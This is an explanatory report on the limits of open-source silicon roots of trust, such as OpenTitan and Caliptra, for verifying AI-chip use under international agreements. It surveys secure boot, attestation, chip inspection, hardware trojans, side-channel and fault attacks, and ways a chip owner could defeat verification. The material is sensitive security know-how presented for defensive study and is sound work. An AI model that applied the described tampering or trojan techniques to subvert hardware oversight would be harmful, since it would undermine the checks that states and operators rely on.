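# Limits of open-source silicon roots of trust for verifiable AI hardware

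## What an open-source root of trust is and what three groups say about it

A root of trust is a small security chip, or a block of circuits inside a larger chip, that a device relies on before anything else. It checks the device's software before the software runs and holds the secret keys the device uses to identify itself. Manufacturers have put them in computers for well over a decade, nearly always with secret designs. The designers of an open-source root of trust publish its digital design for anyone to read, test and reuse. The two main examples are OpenTitan, which the British non-profit lowRISC maintains with Google and other partners, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established in 2022 for data-centre chips.

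Some researchers in AI governance propose building on such designs to verify how companies and states use AI chips, for instance to confirm that nobody trained a model with more computing power than a treaty allows. This is harder than keeping malware off a laptop, because two parties that distrust each other would both have to trust the chip, and one of them would have physical possession of the hardware.

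### How a root of trust checks software

Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that nobody can verify that a machine is running the intended code by relying on that code's own report. The check has to start with something an attacker cannot rewrite and extend outwards from there. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding bugs in root-of-trust code, describes the sequence.

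A root of trust starts with secure boot. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program from read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the silicon. This program checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware against a public key that is also in permanent storage, such as fuses that the factory can burn only once. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next stage in the same way.

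A valid signature shows that an authorised party approved the firmware, but an old version with a known security flaw may also have a valid signature. So the chip also performs measured boot, in which each stage computes a hash of the next stage's firmware before that stage runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. These hashes, called "measurements", record exactly which software the chip loaded.

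Attestation lets a remote party check the record. Under a widely used scheme called DICE, each chip holds a Unique Device Secret (UDS) and combines it with the measurements to derive another secret for each stage, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI). In simplified form, CDI = F(UDS, hash of the firmware), where F is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The chip derives signing keys from the CDI and uses them to sign its measurements. Altering the firmware therefore changes the keys, and a remote party who knows the expected keys and hashes will notice.

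Earl Grey, OpenTitan's first chip design, splits this chain between two parties. Its ROM accepts a first stage signed by the "Silicon Creator", the party behind the chip. That stage then checks firmware signed by the chip's current owner, so the owner can install new firmware without asking the manufacturer. Attestation prevents the owner from hiding the change if the keys stay secret and the circuits work as designed.

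That proviso matters a lot because the hash covers only firmware, and no step in the sequence measures the transistors that compute the hash. The ROM and the circuit design also can't be changed after fabrication, so, as MacDonald and colleagues point out, a flaw in either persists in every device already in the field.

### From source code to silicon

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish mainly register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through a chip's logic from one clock tick to the next. OpenTitan's *Open source silicon root of trust* reports that the project has more than 446,000 lines of RTL, including the code that tests the design.

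This text goes through several steps before it becomes a physical chip. A synthesis program converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Layout software then places every gate and draws the wires, producing a geometric plan in many layers. Engineers send the finished plan to the foundry, a step called "tape-out". The foundry turns the plan into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. The factory then cuts up the wafer, tests and packages the chips, and loads them with their secrets and public keys.

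Only part of this path is open. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* page lists other things builders will need, including analog components such as the entropy source (the circuit that supplies random numbers), the foundry's own designs for memories and power, and vendor-specific software. These belong to silicon vendors and foundries and are typically closed. In 2025, Google described the production chip as having a "fully transparent design and origin", which is hard to reconcile with lowRISC's list. A reader of the public repository can study all the digital logic but not everything that ends up on the die. This matters for the entropy source because key generation depends on good random numbers.

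### Separate chips and built-in blocks

Earl Grey is a discrete root of trust, a separate chip in its own package that a manufacturer solders onto a circuit board. Caliptra is an integrated one, a block of RTL that a chip company adds to its own processor design so that both are made on the same piece of silicon. OpenTitan also has an integrated version, Darjeeling, and a smaller one, Peppermint, for wearables and other low-power devices.

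A discrete root of trust communicates with the processor it guards over wires on the board, and somebody with access to the board can interfere with those wires. Google (2024), describing its server security, warned that attackers can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the relatively slow bus that connects it, and that a block embedded in the processor is harder to compromise. Google's own architecture uses both types, with Caliptra inside processors and a discrete Titan chip on the board between the memory that stores the boot firmware and the components that start from it.

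Whoever manufactures an AI chip with a built-in root of trust also manufactures the part that is supposed to report on the chip. This is a drawback for verification between rivals, though an ordinary cloud operator can mostly ignore it. A discrete root-of-trust chip could at least come from a different factory that both sides choose.

An integrated block is also large in absolute terms, though small compared with its host. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, excluding memory. Roughly 62% of those gates are cryptographic hardware. The largest single item, at 521,368 gates, is an accelerator for signatures and key exchange designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

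Both projects have moved beyond prototypes. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (4 March 2026) that Chromebooks on sale contained OpenTitan Earl Grey chips made by Nuvoton. It said it was also working to bring the chips into its data centres and expected to have them there later that year. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that this has happened. lowRISC's page now mentions use in "several Google products and services", which might include data centres. Darjeeling is further behind. The chip company Rivos announced a tape-out in October 2025, according to OpenTitan's *Since 2018*, and plans to use the block in server processors.

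lowRISC notes that the Nuvoton and Rivos chips are not sold on the open market. For most people who want to examine an OpenTitan chip, the practical option today is to buy a Chromebook and take it apart, although Google said in its announcement that people could buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or have it made themselves.

It is less clear which chips contain Caliptra, and this matters more here because its designers built it to go inside processors such as GPUs. In *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, Mains (2026), then director of the CHIPS Alliance, the industry body that hosts the project, reported "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but named no AI accelerator. Google's 2024 description links Caliptra to CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips), but names no models. Slides on the Ironwood TPU from Google (2025) list an "integrated root-of-trust", and Jon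 Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists a silicon root of trust among the features of AMD's MI455X GPU. Either could be Caliptra, since both companies founded the project, but the descriptions are too generic to tell. Development continues, and the programme that the CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for an October industry summit had sessions on Caliptra version 2.2 and speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. It seems that AI accelerators now come with roots of trust, and that an outsider cannot easily tell which of them have an open one.

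### The developers' case for openness

Google's argument for OpenTitan comes from its experience buying security chips. It began shipping devices with off-the-shelf chips in 2009, but the vendors gave it little or no access to the source. By 2014 it had concluded that it could not fully assess the security of products built on these chips. It first responded by designing its own, and in 2018 it began OpenTitan, which lets anyone inspect the design.

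Publishing the design alone would not persuade many engineers, so OpenTitan also publishes its test results. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, automated systems run over 40,000 tests nightly, coverage stays above 90%, and anyone can read the results on a public dashboard. Coverage is the share of the design's code and intended behaviours that the tests exercise, and it does not estimate how many bugs remain. Researchers can report vulnerabilities through a formal channel. Before deployment, Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton also worked with an outside group, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, on a laboratory evaluation of the physical chips.

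Caliptra's founders make a similar argument. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025), writing for Microsoft, gave two reasons for going open source in a mostly closed industry. The first is transparency, backed by independent audits, formal verification by outside firms and attention from academics. The second is consistency, because if many manufacturers use the same block, work to harden it benefits all of them.

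There is now some evidence on how well this works. MJOLNIR, the system that MacDonald and colleagues built, sets AI agents to read root-of-trust code, argue over suspected flaws and write tests that reproduce them. Maintainers have confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware and the rest spread over five other targets in Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project. (The count includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, such as physical access.)

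Supporters of open designs can fairly say that public code, threat models and test tools let outsiders repeat this kind of search. But the bugs were in code that experts had been reviewing in public for years. In a test of MJOLNIR on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the stronger of the two AI models found 17. Openness probably makes the search cheaper, but it provides no way to know when the search is complete.

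### Huang's objection

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who has designed chips and an open-source laptop, accepts most of this but thinks it misses the point. In a 2019 essay, bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, he concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning he had no inherent reason to trust either. He grants that an open design can be more correct and can make the designer's intentions plain, but his doubt is about the physical device the buyer receives.

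Huang's view comes from practice. He has edited chip masks and found chips "surprisingly malleable, even post tape-out". He also spent a decade dealing with fakes and undisclosed substitutions in supply chains, where couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers all have a chance to tamper. An attacker can even buy a product, alter it and return it to the shop, where another customer may buy it. Software users can use a hash to check that their copy of a program matches the reviewed original, but hardware has no equivalent check. The computer that checks the hash is also hardware, and a malicious chip in it could report that bad code is good.

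Huang drew three principles from this. The first is that complexity hinders verification. Ideally, a non-technical user, or a friend whom that user trusts, could confirm that the device is what it should be. Automated inspection tools don't solve the problem, because somebody then has to verify the tools. The second is to verify entire systems, not just components, since a perfect processor doesn't help if the keyboard has a backdoor. For this reason he called OpenTitan laudable and valuable but insufficient by itself to protect a user's private matters. The third is that end users should be able to verify and seal their own hardware. They inspect it, have it generate its keys, and then seal it so they don't have to inspect it again each time it leaves their sight. If a central authority verifies the hardware and makes the keys, everything between that authority and the user remains open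 to attack.

Following these rules means giving up a lot of functionality. Betrusted, a device that Huang and two collaborators began designing according to them, handles secure messages, login codes and digital currency but cannot browse the web. Its keyboard is simple enough to check by holding it up to a light.

Huang was writing for private individuals, and some of his standards can be looser when the user is a government. A government can examine chips in laboratories instead of relying on visual inspection by its citizens, and it can destroy a sample of them for study. His third principle is harder to apply because it assumes a single user who owns the device and wants it to be trustworthy. In treaty verification, the owner is the party under suspicion, and the other side would not accept a device that only the owner had inspected and sealed.

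### A device that two rivals must trust

Compute-governance researchers, who study how control over AI chips might support rules on AI, start from that situation. They call the party whose chips are examined the Prover and the party that examines them the Verifier. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that states could in principle ask a neutral inspector to look at everything and report only whether the rules had been kept, but they doubt that the major powers could agree on one. They propose instead a device called the flexHEG, which puts an AI chip and an auditable "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof casing.

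Neither side could supply this device from a secret design. If the Verifier built it, the Prover would suspect espionage, because the guarantee processor can read the data going in and out of the AI chip, including the weights of unreleased models. The Prover would also suspect sabotage, such as a hidden command that shuts down its data centre in a crisis. If the Prover built it, the Verifier would have to assume that the device reports whatever the Prover likes. Even if the device reported accurately at first, the Prover would have physical control of it afterwards, and someone who opened the casing and copied the signing key could produce valid attestations for computations that never took place.

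David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, divided these demands according to the three classic properties of information security. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) assigned confidentiality and integrity to the owner. Even after firmware updates, the hardware must never become a tool for covertly reading or altering the owner's data. The governing side gets partial control over availability, the ability to run a computation at all. It can block certain computations "regardless of what the owner tries to do", even if foreign governments secretly help the owner. Any limit must follow from a disclosed policy, which protects the owner from a secret off-switch.

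An open design is the obvious first step toward meeting both sets of demands, because each side's engineers can read the same files and look for anything the other side has hidden. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole mechanism to be open source and auditable. They don't consider this enough, and also ask for protection against tampering by states and a supply chain secured and monitored to every party's satisfaction.

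Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make similar demands in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a wider survey of verification methods. They call for highly vetted open-source designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing inside AI chips, and for "mutually vetted devices" as monitoring equipment outside the chips. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges, and they expect that a determined state could circumvent hardware-based verification until there is substantial progress on the research problems they list. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful. They are confident that some variant of their proposal is technically feasible, though they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

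Publishing the design also gives it to attackers. Google answers with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows everything about it except the key. This is a good answer for signatures and boot checks, but a weaker one when the attacker owns the chip, has months alone with it, and wants to extract the key itself.

Three questions divide these positions. The first is whether anyone can show that a manufactured chip matches its published design. The developers' tests and reviews mostly concern the design, and Huang denies that users can practically verify a complex chip, but the governance proposals require that both sides can do so. The second is whether the chip can withstand attack by its own owner, since OpenTitan's ownership model serves the owner but a treaty would have to guard against them. The third is whether a separate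 security chip can constrain a GPU at all, given that checking a processor's firmware at start-up is a much smaller task than controlling what the processor then computes.

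## Can anyone check that the manufactured chip matches the published design?

This check requires a complete published design and a way to compare a chip with it. OpenTitan provides only part of the design. It omits the closed components on lowRISC's list, including the entropy source, sensors and memories. Chips are also hard to obtain. A laboratory that wanted a few hundred to dissect would have to remove them from Chromebooks or ask the manufacturer, who would then choose which ones to supply.

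### How much a "mostly open" chip leaves closed

Huang has since helped to design a more open chip, the Baochip-1x, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes on a 22-nanometre process (a label for how fine the features are, with smaller numbers meaning finer). In *Baochip-1x*, a post on his blog, bunnie studios, he says that everything on the chip that can "compute" on data is on GitHub, where anyone can inspect and simulate it. The closed parts include the bus that carries data between processor and memory, the physical USB interface, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input/output pads. Huang argues that these are effectively "wires", since whatever goes in at one end should come out at the other. He concedes that nobody can definitively rule out a back door in them, but thinks testing them from the outside covers a broad range of possibilities.

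This is a good argument against accidental faults but a weaker one against sabotage. Every key and instruction may cross the bus. A bus that altered one word after a secret trigger would pass an outside test unless the tester happened to activate the trigger. The regulators and clock don't carry data, but they set the conditions under which the open logic works.

The die also contains a second processor, a proprietary ARM core. Huang could afford the chip because he "hitchhiked" on one designed mainly by the company Crossbar, whose version runs on the ARM core, and each product uses only one of the two processors. The ARM core can compute, so Huang's claim holds only if the switch that disables it works. Baochip's documentation also lists the details of the built-in self-test routines as closed, which matters because Huang's method for verifying chips relies on self-tests.

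Even so, doing much better today would be hard. Huang estimates that a fully open supply chain for competitive chips could be more than a decade away. Certification also pushes vendors towards secrecy. As he understands the Common Criteria, a widely used security standard, evaluators mark a chip down if public source code makes a flaw easier to find and exploit.

### Checking one chip and using another

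Even if somebody published everything, Huang's main objection, which is about timing, would still apply. A computer can hash a program immediately before running it, which leaves an attacker almost no time to swap the program after the check. In his 2019 essay for bunniestudios, Huang calls this closing the gap between "time of check" and "time of use".

Chip buyers still lack a practical way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design. A laboratory can see the transistors by stripping the chip down and photographing it with a scanning electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. X-ray ptychography can image the inside of an intact chip, but it needs a particle accelerator as its light source. It is also slow, taking about three hours for 20 cubic microns according to bunnie studios' 2024 post *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. The chip must then be shipped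 back through the same couriers and customs officials who might have tampered with it earlier.

Huang's compromise for private users is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip full of generic logic that its owner configures after buying it. The configuration is a file, so people can inspect it much as they inspect software. The owner can also randomise where each function sits, so an attacker in the factory doesn't know which cells to corrupt. But FPGAs are expensive, the one he chose has a closed design itself, and the approach doesn't help with a root of trust already fixed inside a GPU.

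Governments can also destructively test a random sample of chips and draw conclusions about the rest. If a fraction p of a large batch is altered, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, this must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). That means destroying 299 chips if 1% of the batch is altered, or 2,995 if 0.1% is altered. Both figures assume that the test never misses an altered chip. If the test catches only half of the altered chips it examines, the 1% case requires 598 chips.

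How much inspecting a sample of chips helps depends on who is cheating and why. If someone altered the mask at the foundry, every chip printed from it has the change, so properly inspecting one chip would be enough to find it. Chips swapped in a warehouse could be confined to a few machines, which makes them easier to miss. If 500 chips in a batch of 100,000 were altered, a random sample of 299 would include none of them about 22% of the time. When a sample is clean, altered chips are probably rare in the batch, but any particular surviving chip could still be one of them.

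This may be tolerable for the Verifier. Baker and colleagues concentrate on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. To hide a training run on 5,000 of 100,000 chips, the Prover would have to alter 5% of the chips, and a random sample of 59 would probably include an altered one. The Prover, who worries about espionage, is worse off, since a single altered chip in the right server might be enough to leak a valuable model. Sampling is also much cheaper for small separate security chips, because with an integrated root of trust such as Caliptra, every sample uses up a whole processor.

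### What an electron microscope can find

The 95% figure depends on how reliably the inspection detects changes. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, measured this reliability. It looked for changes to the standard cells, the ready-made logic gates from which designers assemble a chip, in four chips made on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so the "red team" edited the design files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch. For each chip it made ten changes, adding four cells where the layout had only filler and replacing six cells with others. The "blue team", which didn't know what had changed, milled and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer, and used software to compare each cell with the layout.

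| Process | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

Finding 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and a person can review a few hundred false alarms. The three missed changes were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers hoped better images would reveal such changes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* notes that one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at that size.

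Imaging many samples takes a long time, though. The 28-nanometre scan covered slightly less than one square millimetre. At that rate, imaging 299 samples with one microscope would take almost 15 months. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security block, or working in parallel, with several microscopes or beams and a different layer exposed on each of several copies of the chip. The parallel approach needs more equipment and destroys more chips.

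Better images would only partly solve this problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same photographs to find out whether the misses came from blurry pictures or from the cells themselves. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove most of the noise. Then, for every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, they compared the vias, the small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. At 28 nanometres, five such pairs had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had some that were nearly identical.

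Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites. An inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, can look just like a buffer, which passes the 1 along. An attacker with access to the layout file can swap one for the other without moving a wire. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre layout, or three at 65 nanometres, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers tested the altered layouts in simulation but did not manufacture them. This simple back door would be exposed as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded, and a version with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps.

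The designer can defend against this attack by telling the layout software not to use the nine cell types involved. This increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by only 0.013%, with similarly small effects on speed and power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but no permitted cell would look like it. The researchers' improved detector also found all six replaced cells at every size. At 28 nanometres it cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91, but at 65 nanometres bright artefacts in the images raised the number of false alarms above 5,000.

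Both results assume that the attacker can only exchange cells from the foundry's standard library. Dorschel and colleagues say that against an essentially unrestricted attacker "no practical defenses are feasible". A government with influence over a foundry is much closer to unrestricted than the lone insider they have in mind. They also expect cells to become harder to tell apart as processes shrink, and the leading AI chips are made on far finer processes than 28 nanometres. Inspecting a separate security chip made on an older process is probably realistic, but these studies give little reason to think that inspecting a block inside a modern GPU is.

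### Looking through the back of the chip

Electron microscopy produces sharp images of a chip but leaves it unusable. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to photograph a chip while it is soldered to its board, so the chip inspected can be the one that is used, though the image is blurrier. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can detect some of this light once its infrared filter is removed. Shining an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographing the reflection shows the lowest metal layer. The method works only if the packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as several common types do.

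The wavelength of the light limits how much detail the image can show. In Huang's image of a chip 3.9 millimetres wide, each pixel covers 1.67 microns. A typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 microns tall, less than half a pixel. The image shows memories, data converters and the texture of regions of logic. It can reveal a missing or extra large block, but it can't identify individual gates. By 2024 Huang had built a machine that images whole chips in minutes. He reported that at 130 nanometres it has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates, while at 22 nanometres it can limit hidden additions to a couple of dozen flip-flops, which each store one bit.

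Huang adds an electrical test to cover what the camera misses. Most chips contain scan chains, extra paths that link the registers so that the factory can feed in patterns of bits and check what comes out. Passing such a test is weak evidence against sabotage by itself, because a malicious circuit can detect the test and behave correctly until it ends. But doing this takes extra gates, and the camera inspection limits how many an attacker could hide. Huang therefore proposes making the test so complicated that faking it would take more gates than that limit allows.

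The combination is promising, but Huang calls it probabilistic. He writes that on the most advanced processes, the test would have to be hard enough that faking it takes hundreds of gates. He expects to use the method mainly on separate security chips at 22 or 28 nanometres. Manufacturers would also have to share their normally secret test patterns and leave the scan chains usable. Many manufacturers disable the chains after factory testing because an attacker can use them to read out everything in the chip. Huang suggests letting the user run the test once and then permanently disconnect the chain. Under a treaty, the two sides would have to agree on who does this and when.

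Huang's most recent work uses the infrared camera to look for hidden memory. A careful boot process wipes or hashes all the known memory so that no malicious code can survive there. But a dishonest designer could add a few kilobytes that respond only to a secret sequence of commands, and software would have practically no chance of finding them. bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) shows that an infrared image of the Baochip-1x rules out whole extra memory blocks, because even the smallest block is far larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve. An inspector can also count the columns within a block by looking at their supporting circuits. Individual rows are too small to see, so somebody might hide a few dozen bytes in extra rows.

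Reducing the possible hidden memory from kilobytes to dozens of bytes removes most of the room for malicious code. It helps a root of trust less, because a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, and Huang mentions that a spare row might hold a copied key. The attacker would still need logic to fill the row and read it out. How easily the camera would catch such a row depends on the attacker. If the attacker is limited to memory designs that the foundry approves, an extra row would also need a larger address decoder, the circuit that selects rows, and Huang argues that this would be noticeable. If the attacker works inside the foundry and can customise the memory, he calls detection by infrared "a coin toss", though he thinks it probable at 22 nanometres. A suspicious result could justify examining that chip under an electron microscope, which would destroy it.

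### Trojans with no extra parts

The hardest trojans to find don't add gates or move wires. Manufacturers dope a transistor's silicon with traces of other elements, which determine how each region conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni et al., 2013) showed that changing only the type of dopant can make a gate always output 1, without changing any metal layer or outline.

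They applied this to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a 128-bit random value under a 128-bit random key to produce its output. The trojan fixes the whole key and all but n bits of the value, so an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. With n = 32, that is about four billion, which a computer can search quickly, but the output still passed a standard set of randomness tests. The trojan also passed the built-in self-test, which compares a short checksum of the output with a stored reference, because the altered circuit's different output had the same checksum.

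Huang (2023) replied that this target had no protection against trojans. A better self-test would mix state from the chip's normal operation into the checksum, so that a doping change alone would produce a wrong checksum. The attacker would then need extra circuitry to fake the right one. He roughly calculated that, at 28 nanometres, a few bits of such state would force the attacker to add several square microns of circuitry, which the infrared camera should detect.

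That seems right for the random-number generator, but it doesn't obviously hold for the other trojan in the same study. Becker and colleagues changed the doping of two gates so that their power consumption revealed a secret key. The circuit's logic is unchanged, so it would pass any logical self-test, and a camera would find no added circuitry. To detect the trojan, someone would have to measure the power consumption and know what to look for.

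Electron microscopy can detect doping changes, although Huang listed it among the methods that can't. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues had already photographed such changes with an electron microscope in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). Differently doped regions differ in brightness under the beam, and the researchers could distinguish all four relevant combinations. They had to image the layer of contacts just above the transistors, which takes up to 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues consider doing this evenly across a whole chip costly and difficult. An inspector can use this method to find these trojans in a sample, but not in the chip that goes into service.

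Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware trojan and that all the examples came from academia. For most buyers of security chips, ordinary bugs are surely the bigger worry. A treaty between rivals would change the incentives, because a state could gain a great deal by compromising this one chip.

### From the photograph back to the source code

The microscope studies started from the layout file sent to the foundry, which an outside reader of OpenTitan's repository would not have. The public has the RTL, and someone could also make a change during the synthesis and layout steps that turn the RTL into a layout file. Baker and colleagues use the term "hardware design attestation" for the complete task of checking whether a scan of a chip matches its source code, and they list it among the open research problems in verification.

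Their appendix divides the work into two comparisons. An inspector would confirm that the silicon matches the claimed layout, as Puschner and colleagues did for one layer, and then that the layout matches the claimed netlist, with no analog circuits secretly added. Companies already extract circuits from images of chips to investigate failures and to fight lawsuits over intellectual property. The inspector could instead rerun the design software on the published source and compare the results. This kind of check often works for software, because many projects ensure that the same source always produces an identical program. But chip-design tools may produce a different layout on each run, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

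The closed parts have no published source to compare the chip with. Vendors would have to disclose those designs to the inspectors, perhaps confidentially, or both sides would have to accept some black boxes. The boot ROM also needs its own physical check, because firmware in a root of trust reports on itself and a malicious first stage could report the expected hash. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning the memory that holds the first-stage code.

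Baker and colleagues point out that even if an open root of trust matches its published design, the Verifier must also confirm that it is a working part of the larger chip and not a decoy. A GPU could contain a flawless copy of Caliptra and start up without using it. To rule this out, the Verifier would have to trace the block's connections into the proprietary circuits around it, so scanning only the security block would not be enough.

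Baker and colleagues mention overseeing manufacturing as an alternative or supplement to scanning. They also note that, for equipment it operates itself, the Verifier has the simpler options of buying from suppliers it trusts or running the same computation on devices from different suppliers and comparing the answers. Neither option is much use for a chip that has to sit in the Prover's servers.

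## How well the chip resists attack, including by its owner

Even a chip manufactured exactly as designed can be attacked once it is in use. A laptop's security chip mainly protects the owner against thieves and malware, and the owner helps by reporting a theft or installing updates. Under an AI treaty, the Prover would hold the chip for years and would also be the party with a reason to break its security. The Prover could equip a good laboratory, perhaps with a state's money, and practise on spare chips of the same model.

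*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security developed to protect users, whereas here the users may be the attackers. It uses an existing three-level scale of adversaries. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, and open attackers spend a great deal and don't care about discovery. A treaty between rivals probably has to deal with covert attackers, since a state that didn't mind discovery could leave the treaty.

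O'Gara and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of protection. A tamper-proof device defeats every relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant one only makes the attack too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector detect tampering quickly and cheaply. A tamper-respondent device reacts to tampering, for instance by deleting its keys. O'Gara and colleagues warn that some attacks are getting easier, partly because electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can alter a finished chip, are getting cheaper.

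The value of an attack depends heavily on whether it scales. Each chip has its own Unique Device Secret, so copying one secret lets the Prover impersonate only that chip. If every GPU had its own root of trust, hiding a training run on 5,000 GPUs would take about 5,000 copied secrets. An attack that needs a week in a laser laboratory for each chip would be impractical at that scale. A design flaw is much more useful to the Prover because it works on every chip.

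### Physical attacks and the Fraunhofer evaluation

bunnie studios' *Towards a More Open Secure Element Chip* describes the ways into a security chip as layers. Software bugs are at the top, followed by logical errors in the hardware, then side channels, and finally direct readout, in which someone inspects the physical structure of the chip to recover its secrets.

Side-channel attacks work because the power a chip uses varies slightly with the data it processes. An attacker records many operations and looks for statistical links between the measurements and possible keys. The usual defence is masking, in which the chip splits a secret value x into two random-looking shares, a and b, so that x = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two bits differ. It computes on the shares separately, and neither share alone reveals anything about x. OpenTitan's block for AES, the most common encryption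 standard, uses a modern form called first-order domain-oriented masking, according to lowRISC's *Security IP*. "First-order" means it protects against an attacker who analyses one point of leakage at a time. An attacker can still succeed by combining the leakage from both shares, though this usually takes far more measurements.

In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip to cause an error, such as skipping the step that rejects a bad signature. OpenTitan's early boot code therefore repeats important checks. It also stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, as MacDonald and colleagues note. These values differ in eight bits, so flipping a single bit can't turn one into the other.

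OpenTitan's designers included an attacker with physical possession of the chip in their threat model, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's physical security testing framework*. Fraunhofer AISEC then tested engineering samples and production chips on the same assumption. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* lists side-channel analysis and fault injection with lasers and electromagnetic pulses among the methods. The team exposed the silicon by etching and milling, and located the sensitive parts by the faint light that working circuits emit. Its targets included the main processor core, the memory and the cryptographic accelerators.

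This is a serious set of tests, but outsiders can't tell how well the chip did. Fraunhofer hasn't published pass rates, a list of flaws or an estimate of how much effort a successful attack would take, and no fuller report seems to be public. lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026) mentions "several hardening measures" that will benefit future tape-outs. That suggests the laboratory found things worth improving in the current hardware, but it doesn't show how serious they were.

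The evaluators were also close to the project. They worked with design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and lowRISC supplied special test firmware. In June 2026, lowRISC announced that Fraunhofer had joined OpenTitan as a testing partner. Such cooperation lets a laboratory test more deeply, but a rival government would probably want its own laboratory to repeat the work.

OpenTitan has made it easier to test a chip's resistance to attack by publishing over 230 tests. The test firmware signals to the laboratory equipment exactly when a sensitive operation starts, which most attackers would have to work out themselves. Anyone can download the tests, but a real chip can run them only if it accepts the test firmware. A chip from a Chromebook presumably accepts only firmware signed for that product, so a Verifier would have to negotiate for unlocked samples.

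Fault resistance is hard to establish before manufacture. Engineers can measure a design's side channels on an FPGA, but lowRISC's *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification* explains that the team does no fault injection there because the results don't carry over reliably to the final chip. Simulation helps, but the decisive tests are done on the manufactured chip, whose circuits can't be changed without making a new version. OpenTitan's partners are now designing one, Earl Grey 2, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* says that work is expected to continue through the first half of 2027.

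### Flaws that a patch can fix

Finding a design flaw may not require a laboratory. MJOLNIR, the AI bug-finding system, scanned Earl Grey's top-level RTL for about $146 and its ROM_EXT firmware, the first boot stage that can change after manufacture, for about $47. Maintainers confirmed all five of its findings in the RTL and all three in the firmware. It also produced a working test in simulation for each of the five hardware flaws.

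MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details while the projects work on fixes. There seems to be no public statement on whether the chips in Chromebooks contain the five hardware flaws.

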